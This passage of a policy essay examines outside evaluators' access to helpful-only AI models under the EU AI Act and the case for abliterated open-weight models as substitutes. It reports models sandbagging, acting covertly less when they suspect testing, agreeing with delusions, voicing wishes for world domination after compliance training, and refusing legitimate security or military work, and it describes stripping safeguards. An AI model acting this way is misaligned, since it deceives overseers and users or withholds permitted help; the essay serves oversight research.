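- enough computing, staff and engineering help, including help to find and fix refusals that lower the scores.

The first item also covers "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", and the Code gives "a helpful-only model version, if it exists" as an example.

Developers often have to build a helpful-only model on purpose, and the phrase "if it exists" means this sentence doesn't require them to. A company without one could offer its normal model with the classifiers off, if that is the least protected version it has. The words "as appropriate" may give companies more discretion, though it isn't clear whether they apply to the choice of version or only to the technical details listed before it.

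Appendix 3.2 partly closes the gap by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If a criminal could train away the model's refusals, a test in which the model kept refusing arguably wouldn't meet this requirement.

Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, and to give them adequate access, information and time, as Appendix 3.4 describes. Signatories can't store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

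One of the two exemptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This would suit a company releasing a cheaper, weaker version of a model it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model must either have been through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company makes the comparison itself, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

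The other exemption applies when a company can't find anyone qualified. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then allow for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some companies may need this exemption. The Code names four risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If ten companies each wanted a separate outside test for each risk, they would need 40 tests per round of releases, and few organisations can do them.

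The rules also require the full assessment before a model goes on the market, so outsiders might never test a research model that a company doesn't plan to release, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers evaluators. Many of the 21 probably don't make models advanced enough for that chapter to apply to them. The experts who led its drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's systemic-risk obligations.

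Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but Euronews (2025) points out that it still has to comply with the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list of signatories either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't adhere to the Code have to demonstrate compliance some other way. They might do so by providing access to a helpful-only model, but the Code's sentence about such models doesn't bind them.

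Companies that signed the Code haven't always given the access it describes. OpenAI and Google reported two to three weeks for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, less than the Code's 20 business days (four weeks), and the index found no report of outside testing for Mistral Large 3. There may be innocent explanations, since the Code offers 20 days only as an example of what is appropriate, and Mistral's model may have been exempt. But the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules when the index came out in July 2026.

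### What the Commission can demand

That changed on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has said that its enforcement for companies that have signed the Code will focus on whether they keep to it.

The power to demand access comes from the AI Act, so it also covers companies that haven't signed. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a company that doesn't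 provide access faces a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission ask for source code, the model's parameters, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for all the access the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluation.

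The regulation's article on access doesn't mention helpful-only models, but it is broad enough to cover them. If a company's employees can use one, the Commission can ask for the same access. If the Commission obtained the model's parameters instead, its experts could remove the refusals themselves, as FAR.AI did with Llama. Companies must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and refusals to half the questions would seem to be such a constraint.

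Companies have less say over the experts than over evaluators they hire themselves. They can object that an expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but the Commission decides. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties would count against a firm like Accenture, which has a large business partnership with Anthropic. They could also count against Apollo Research or SecureBio, since the evaluators with the most experience of unreleased models mostly got it by working with the companies.

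Article 92 is a power to investigate, so it doesn't give anyone routine access. The AI Office needs one of the two grounds and must first consult a board of EU member states. For ordinary releases, the Code is still the main source of access, and under it the company chooses the evaluators.

### How much access is adequate

The Code leaves the meaning of "adequate" and "appropriate" open, and companies and evaluators could disagree about both. Charnock and colleagues try to settle this by separating three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the one before. The table shows the main contents of each level.

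| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Model access | Prompts and answers, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data, probabilities of possible next words, classifier responses | All internal activity, training with the evaluator's own objective, direct access to classifiers |
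| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Detailed test methods, tool and sampling settings | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed make-up of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

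The levels are meant to match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This matching is the researchers' interpretation, and they accept that others could read the Code differently.

Deeper levels of access let evaluators find rare behaviour in fewer attempts. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a particular harmful one-word answer. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the interface shows the probability of each possible next word, the evaluator can read that probability from a single attempt. But evaluators need more time to make use of deeper access, so granting it doesn't justify a shorter evaluation. Information about the model can't replace deeper access, because an evaluator with a complete description of the training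 data could still miss a hidden backdoor that only shows up in the model's internal activity.

Helpful-only models are in AL1 because the taxonomy sorts access by how much of a model's workings an evaluator can see or change. A company can give evaluators access to a helpful-only model without revealing the model's internals, so trade secrets are a weak reason for refusing.

For the same reason, the levels are a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A person planning an attack would get more help from a helpful-only model than from the public model's word probabilities, even though access to the probabilities is one level higher. AL1 access exposes little of the company's technology but may still endanger other people, so a company deciding whom to trust has to consider the two risks separately.

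Charnock and colleagues think the Code requires at least AL1, even for a minor update. They argue this partly from Measure 3.5, which they summarize as requiring signatories to give external evaluators the least protected model versions, along with their chains of thought, for monitoring after release. They reason that sharing the same versions before release should carry similar risks and costs, so a company that must do one has little reason to object to the other. They also consider AL2 clearly feasible, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. No outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

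Evaluators also have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, one of which is enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, the company's existing test results, and information about training and known vulnerabilities. The forum wants evaluators to be able to train the model further if customers can. Under AEF-1, an evaluator could reasonably decline to test a model's biological knowledge if the model kept refusing to answer. But "enough" is no more exact than "adequate", and an evaluator that declines may lose the work to a less demanding one.

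### Why Apollo wants more than outputs

A helpful-only model is good evidence of what a model can do when it tries, but it is less useful for finding out what a model would choose to do. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the AI auditing institute AVERI, addresses this second question. It argues that models now recognise tests so often that outputs alone can't show whether a model would deceive people in real use.

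The best evidence comes from Apollo's project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reasoning about being tested therefore made o3 less likely to act covertly, and the researchers could show this only because they could edit that reasoning.

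A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, but the model put its suspicion into words at a rate of only 0.8%. An outsider reading the chain of thought would have seen only the suspicions put into words. Methods for interpreting internal activity can be wrong, and the o3 experiment covered one model. Still, both results suggest that an evaluator without deeper access could mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour in general.

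Apollo and AVERI therefore want evaluators to have, at a minimum:

- the raw chain of thought and all relevant tools
- the ability to train the model further
- versions with reduced safeguards
- the model's internal activity as it produces an answer.

Proponents of a duty to give access want outside evaluators to be able to use any method a company has for suppressing its model's awareness of tests. More generally, outside evaluators should get whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

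This rule of parity is easier to apply than "adequate access", because the company's own practice sets the standard. A company that used a helpful-only model in its own biology tests would have to give outside biology testers access to it. The rule would do little about a company that tests its own models badly, though, and it might discourage companies from building better tools that they would have to share. Apollo also has an interest in the rule, since it carries out evaluations of this kind.

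Apollo and AVERI make a weaker case for access to helpful-only versions than for internal access. They say such versions could reveal deceptive tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed. That is possible, but helpful-only training can also create bad tendencies, as it apparently did in OpenAI's GPT-4o. An evaluator who found a helpful-only model scheming would need a way to tell whether the released model had the same underlying tendency.

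### Microsoft's objection

Companies resisted some of these duties while the Code was still a draft. The second draft would have required them to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with time, engineering support and computing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objects that this went far beyond the industry's "still-evolving norms", in which companies give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It asks for the Code to recognise other kinds of outside assessment after release, such as independent research, responsible disclosure of flaws and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

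No company's name appears on the paper, but an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary filed it and sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the opposite. In its own entry, the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), the Institute says the Code should require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

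Microsoft's concern about security was reasonable, and the final Code partly addresses it. Companies must provide "adequate" access while taking account of the risks to the model's security. Evaluators must have proper security of their own and agree to protect commercial secrets. The controls that Charnock and colleagues propose, such as temporary accounts and access through an interface, would also let evaluators use a model without the company handing it over. Microsoft has since signed the Code.

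The alternatives in the paper wouldn't replace a duty to give access. A bug bounty on the public product can show whether somebody can get past the safeguards, but not how much the model could help them afterwards. It also starts after release, when the company has already decided the model is safe enough to sell. The companies set the industry's norms themselves, and a duty is meant to stop them from being the only ones who set the rules.

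The objection about cost is harder to answer. Requiring developers to support outside evaluations doesn't give them more staff who can do the work, and the burden would be much heavier for a small developer than for Google. The Code allows smaller companies to ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

### Commitments and laws in the United States

The White House accord of September 2026, to which OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments, is voluntary. In it, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments, but an assessment can be independent without involving a helpful-only model.

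Apollo and AVERI argue that unreliable tests would undermine the aims of two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but they don't cite either law as giving evaluators a right to any version of a model. They suggest that governments could secure deeper access through EU guidance on what counts as the state of the art, and through the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, under which the US government could set standard evaluations for AI it buys for high-stakes uses. As a customer, a government can refuse to buy a model that outsiders haven't tested properly, without imposing a general duty on developers.

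If a law requires an audit or an outside assessment without specifying which version of the model must be tested, a company may be able to comply by having the public version tested with its refusals in place.

### Evaluators have rights that researchers lack

The company chooses the evaluator under the Code and the accord, and the Commission does under Article 92. A researcher whom neither has chosen can't use any of these arrangements to demand access to a helpful-only model.

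Academics could also fill the role. The Code's suggested qualifications for an evaluation team include a doctorate or three years' relevant work, and a university biologist could answer a company's public call or the Commission's call for experts. The access after release in Measure 3.5 might suit academics better than a few weeks of access before a launch. But they would need security arrangements that satisfy the company and would have to agree to protect its confidential information. If their agreement defined confidential information as broadly as OpenAI's published excerpts do, it would include every answer the helpful-only model gave them.

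Evaluators under the Code also do narrower work than researchers. They test one company's model for systemic risks, to help decide whether those risks are acceptable. A psychologist studying how helpful-only training changes a model's character might want versions from before and after that training, and a computer scientist studying refusals might want helpful-only models from five companies. Neither project is part of a risk assessment, so a company could refuse both without breaking the Code.

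## The case for open weights as the independent researcher's substitute

A researcher can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and study the result without being selected by a company or regulator. Nobody has to approve the research questions, and the access doesn't expire. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Four of the paper's authors work at UK AISI, which has access to closed models through companies, so the view isn't limited to people who have only open models to study.

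Some organisations that make open models argue the same. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes training data and code along with its Olmo models, says that trust should come from independent researchers examining the evidence and not just from a developer's assurances (*Who gets to understand AI?*, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that red teams working on an open model can use the same tools as a real attacker. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, which releases open models.

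NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by 25 companies and other organisations in July 2026, suggests that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in this view because they sell open models, the chips that run them or services built on them. But their argument that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect holds regardless of those interests.

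### What a downloaded copy allows

A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, whereas a company can change or retire a model it hosts. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated them between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets users choose an exact version, keeps old versions available for a reasonable period and assures users that it will continue to do so.

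Governments can also cut off access to a closed model. According to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline under an export-control order. A researcher halfway through a study of either would have had to stop. The host of an open model can take it down too, so Michaelov and colleagues recommend keeping a copy.

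With an open model, a researcher can separate the model from the product around it. If a closed product refuses a question, an outsider may not know whether the refusal came from the model itself, a filter or a hidden system prompt. Anyone with the weights can run the model alone, then add filters and system prompts one at a time.

The researcher can then abliterate the model or train it further on compliant answers. Dombrowski and colleagues, whose safety-gap toolkit does both, call the resulting models "helpful-only", though the original developers didn't make these versions.

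Researchers also retrain open models to have a known flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, and then check whether their methods can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that the results depend strongly and unpredictably on how the researchers did the training. With open weights, a sceptical team can train the same flaw into a model differently and see if the result holds.

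Closed models are good enough for some research. A single success proves that a model can do something, even if the company withdraws it the next day. Michaelov and colleagues think closed models could in principle also be used to measure and compare behaviour, if companies solved the problem of changing versions and, for comparisons, revealed more about the product around the model. They rule closed models out for research on internal mechanisms.

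Researchers can't answer every question with weights alone, either. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, calls a model released without its training data "open distribution", because researchers can run it but can't see how its developer built it. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities needed Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints, as well as the finished model's weights, to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress.

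### Freedom to publish

Under OpenAI's published agreements, an outside tester may need OpenAI's permission to disclose a helpful-only model's outputs, even long after the public version comes out. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model has signed no such agreement, so they can publish an unflattering score the day they get it.

Licences still limit what researchers can share. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) released most of its stripped models but withheld five based on Google's Gemma 2, because Google's policy forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters and may forbid sharing the results. The paper could still report its measurements. It also withheld the models' answers to harmful prompts, as a careful researcher would under any licence.

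The terms of service for closed models can rule out some experiments. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), a comparison of four tools for removing refusals, leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini because modifying them this way would break their terms. It lists several fields that need models without refusals, including psychology, security testing and the study of bias. For example, an auditor can't find out what a model has learned about a sensitive subject if the model declines to discuss it.

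The freedom is also less useful to researchers who can't afford the hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the most powerful open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as the Llama model that was too large for Dombrowski and colleagues to abliterate. Some companies now rent out models with the refusals already removed. SC Media reports that one of them, Abliteration.ai, offers modified versions of models like Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through a web browser or an API. Renting solves the hardware problem, but the researcher again depends on a company that can change or withdraw the model.

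### Research that needed an open model

Hugging Face turned to an open model after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving a model many real attack commands. They first tried closed models, which Fortune identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

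A closed model's API would have blocked the analysis and sent stolen credentials to another company. But Hugging Face doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2, so the case supports having an open model available more than removing a model's safeguards. Hugging Face also says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Another group did have to remove refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models refuse legitimate military questions. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main test, and the researchers ran it on 31 public models and three military ones. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. The researchers then abliterated a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already trained for military use, and the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points. They could have measured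 a closed model's refusals through its interface, but abliterating it would have required access to its weights. The higher answer rate doesn't show that the extra answers were correct.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines whether abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, also changes its decisions on an unrelated subject. The researchers had the original and abliterated versions of two models, from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each of the four versions attempted every prediction five times, making 5,400 decisions. Everything else, including the prompt, stayed the same. Abliteration made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. The researchers could not have made this comparison with a closed model, because they would have had only the original version.

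The study is also a warning to anyone who downloads a ready-made stripped model. The researchers' pilot had produced a different main result, which disappeared once they compared copies prepared in the same way. An outdated template in another copy had been garbling their prompts without producing an error message.

The last example concerns how to build safer models. Developers usually add refusals at the end of training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tests whether safety measures survive abliteration better if developers start during pretraining. The researchers abliterated open models with different kinds of safety pretraining, then counted how often each still refused. Models whose pretraining combined several measures, including filtered data and examples of refusals, refused harmful requests more often than the others. Outsiders couldn't run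 this experiment on a closed model, because they can't edit its parameters and no company sells versions that differ only in their pretraining.

### Anyone else can do the same

A terrorist can download an open-weight model without permission, just as a virologist can. The developer can't see what either of them asks it, close the terrorist's account or take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

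Open models can also make closed ones less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use them to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because companies monitor their use.

The Financial Times showed in May 2026 that removing a model's safeguards takes little skill. Using a free tool, its reporters removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware (The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the article). In tests with the security company Alice, modified models answered questions about biological weapons and malware that the originals refused to answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded those models 13 million times. These are his own figures,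 and the downloads could come from far fewer people.

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published a larger test. It gave more than 130 models 627 requests whose answers might help someone plan an attack. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently (CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). All 13 abliterated models failed. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated copy scored about 3.

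Many models failed with their safeguards in place. Of the 134 that Tech Against Terrorism ranked, 81 failed, 51 gave some useful advice, and two passed (The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026)). Users who claimed to be safety researchers got a usable answer 16.9% of the time, compared with just under 2% for users who said they were terrorists. An honest researcher would therefore still have failed to get a usable answer about five times in six, and a terrorist who falsely claimed to be a researcher could have done equally well.

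According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its test measures only whether a model gives the requested information, not whether anyone could use it in an attack. Some of the answers may have been wrong, too vague to use or easy to find elsewhere. The only evidence Tech Against Terrorism found of terrorists or extremist groups using the models was one chatbot. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described National Socialist had made it from a stripped model and was charging for access. The lack of other cases is only weak reassurance, because people can run these models on their own computers, where nobody records what they ask.

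### How many there are

Estimates of the number of stripped models differ partly because they count different things. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original stripped models on Hugging Face from compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, says Hugging Face listed about 600 models as abliterated in 2024.

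| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Weidmann's tool, by his count | Over 3,500 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

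The largest figure probably includes many copies of the same models, and a model advertised as answering everything may not do so. Most stripped models are also far from the frontier. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop.

Stripped models are very hard to remove because other people repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on more than one site. Deleting the original leaves these copies in circulation. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The others could have had legitimate or harmful uses.

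### Whether researchers make it worse

Researchers can reply that these models will exist whatever they do. If a university team removes the safeguards from Llama 3.1 on its own computers and publishes only the scores, a criminal who could already download such a model gains almost nothing. Stopping the team's work would leave that download available and deprive everyone else of the findings. This is a good defence of most of the studies described above.

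This argument is a weaker defence of publishing a new stripped model or a better tool for making one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports finding no other public stripped version of OLMo-2-32B, so its own five are behind an access request. But approval is automatic, so anyone who requests access gets it.

Tools can have a much larger effect. 10a Labs estimates that people produced about 89 original stripped models per month before Weidmann released his tool in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, as more open models came out. But people used the tool to make over half of the new stripped models in its first full month, so its release very likely contributed to the increase.

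Weidmann defends unrestricted models on other grounds. He compares AI to a search engine and told NPR that criminals use it because it is a tool. He also objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. People who share that fear will accept some misuse to prevent that outcome. A safety researcher doesn't have to accept that tradeoff to justify studying a model that is already public.

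Tech Against Terrorism wants companies to keep stripped copies that fail an independent test out of search results and app stores, and to verify the identity of anyone who accesses those copies. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face replied that some of the group's recommendations are "incompatible with open research", and that an abliterated model isn't necessarily a harmful one. An identity check would do little to hinder a skilled researcher or, unfortunately, a determined criminal, since either could strip the original themselves. It would mainly affect people who can't or won't do that, including some psychologists and biologists with good reasons for wanting a stripped model.

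### Why this doesn't justify releasing stronger models

The argument that stripped models exist anyway applies only to models already released. A developer can still withhold a more capable model, but can't undo its release. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of an open-weight developer, accept that the benefits of openness aren't enough to decide whether to release any particular model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that open models are easier to study for safety, but warns that some could enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

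A developer might answer that a rival will release a similar model anyway. This argument is partly right if the rival has already done so, because a second release adds less danger. But it doesn't justify being the first to release a model more capable than any existing open model. If every developer relied on what a rival might do next, together they could justify releasing models of any capability.

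Safety researchers are a tiny share of the people who download a popular model. If the aim is only to help them, a developer could give them access to the model without releasing it to everyone else.

Whoever decides whether to release a model's weights needs to know what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, and few developers appear to have checked. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed tests suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all their standards, and most met none. Governments may not do this testing either, since the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open ones (MacCarthy, 2026).

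Casper and colleagues want developers to make the safeguards on open models harder to remove, or to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that removing the safeguards exposes less. They expect that, with enough effort, someone could still undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this too much trouble for most people. That would protect the public, but it would also hinder a doctoral student with a small grant. If a developer kept dangerous virology out of a model, a researcher who removed its safeguards would learn little about what a closed model trained on that material could do.

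## How closely a safety-stripped open model matches a developer's helpful-only model

A safety-stripped open model could be a poor substitute for a developer's helpful-only model if it still withholds information, if removing its refusals changed the rest of its behaviour, or if it is too weak to reveal much about the leading closed models.

The fullest evidence on the first two problems is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), by researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme and MATS, a research training programme. They tested Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two models based on Alibaba's open Qwen family: Jinx-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B retrained to answer every request, and an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

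The study doesn't include the ideal comparison, which would be between a developer's helpful-only model and a stripped version of the same model, so a fault in the abliterated Qwen could come from the abliteration or from Qwen itself.

### Whether the model stops holding back

Stripping works well on ordinary harmful requests. Jinx and the abliterated Qwen complied with almost everything in StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, and by this measure were more "helpful-only" than two of Anthropic's helpful-only models. Of those two, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused, and Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent.

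Research on hacking often doesn't require stripping an open model's safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

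But a model can answer every question and still leave out information it could give. Alibaba's models avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The researchers measured how often each model refused questions on these subjects or answered them with the party's framing. The table gives the results with reasoning switched on. The refusal column is the difference between the researchers' other two figures.

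| Model | Refused | Answered with the party's framing | Total censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 21% | 72.5% | 93.5% |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5 | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Jinx-32B | 5% | 50% | 55% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abliteration eliminated the refusals, but the model gave propaganda instead, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have given it a perfect score. With reasoning off, the abliterated model's total was 91.5%, again with no refusals, and Opus 4.5's stayed at 0%.

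The contrast between 96.5% and 0% reflects the models' origins more than how their refusals were removed, since the original Qwen was already heavily censored. Still, an outsider who downloads the abliterated Qwen gets that censorship too. Sonnet 4's 6.7% may be noise, because the margin of error includes zero.

The same could happen with dangerous science. If a developer trained its model to give vague or wrong answers about pathogens, the model might still give them after abliteration and so appear to lack the knowledge. The study didn't test this. A researcher could check by asking the model harmless questions that depend on the same knowledge.

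### What else changes

The researchers found a range of other faults, and no model was free of them.

| Fault | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to open-ended questions | Jinx often; abliterated Qwen and Sonnet 4 less so |
| Refusing harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 to some extent |
| Expressing regret after a harmful answer | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agreeing with a user's delusions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 |
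| Underperforming on purpose more than the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |
| Ignoring a system prompt that says to refuse harmful requests | Most of the five |

The misalignment test used eight questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. Jinx's answers recommended dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination, and sometimes included an invented system instruction to "ignore human laws and values". The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and they were milder, usually expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. It was also more likely than the ordinary Sonnet 4 to express unorthodox political views.

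Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often disowned a harmful answer when the user later asked about it. The researchers take this as a sign that the training changed the models' behavior without giving them a consistent character to match.

The researchers tested for deliberate underperformance by giving the models simple arithmetic problems and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in the system prompt. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised this as a test and rejected the premise. The helpful-only version put the assigned goal first and gave wrong answers on purpose much more often. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often.

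The researchers can't tell from these five models what caused the faults, because the models' makers haven't published enough about the training. They therefore trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models themselves. They first used examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. They also added maths problems to preserve the models' general abilities.

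The models showed many of the same faults. They became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on, and they often expressed regret, agreed with delusions and ignored instructions to refuse. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no severe misalignment. This is good evidence that the compliance examples were responsible, rather than further training in itself.

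It also gives some support to using open models as substitutes, since the same recipe produced similar side effects in Claude Haiku and Qwen. The match wasn't exact, because Haiku's misalignment was subtle and often took the form of a wish for greater capabilities.

The details of the training also matter. In a brief experiment, the researchers trained one of the Qwen models on harmful answers that three different models had written to the same prompts. The amount of misalignment depended on which model had written the answers. Two university groups could therefore strip the safety training from the same open model and end up with noticeably different models.

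Starting from a base model doesn't avoid these problems. After training only on harmless maths transcripts, some open base models followed instructions on other subjects but often refused harmful requests. They had presumably learned to refuse during pretraining. Compliance training then often caused more misalignment in base models than in finished assistants.

### Training in a consistent character

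The researchers tried to fix the faults by giving their models a character that suited the behaviour. They wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should act. In one version of the training, they added conversations that questioned the model about parts of the constitution. In the other, they added these conversations and also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

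Both versions reduced misalignment and regret while keeping compliance with harmful requests high. The models also got better at following a system prompt that told them to refuse, and the Qwen models became less censored. The researchers looked for hidden triggers that might bring the misalignment back. A preceding harmful exchange slightly raised misalignment in the models trained on documents, but it stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

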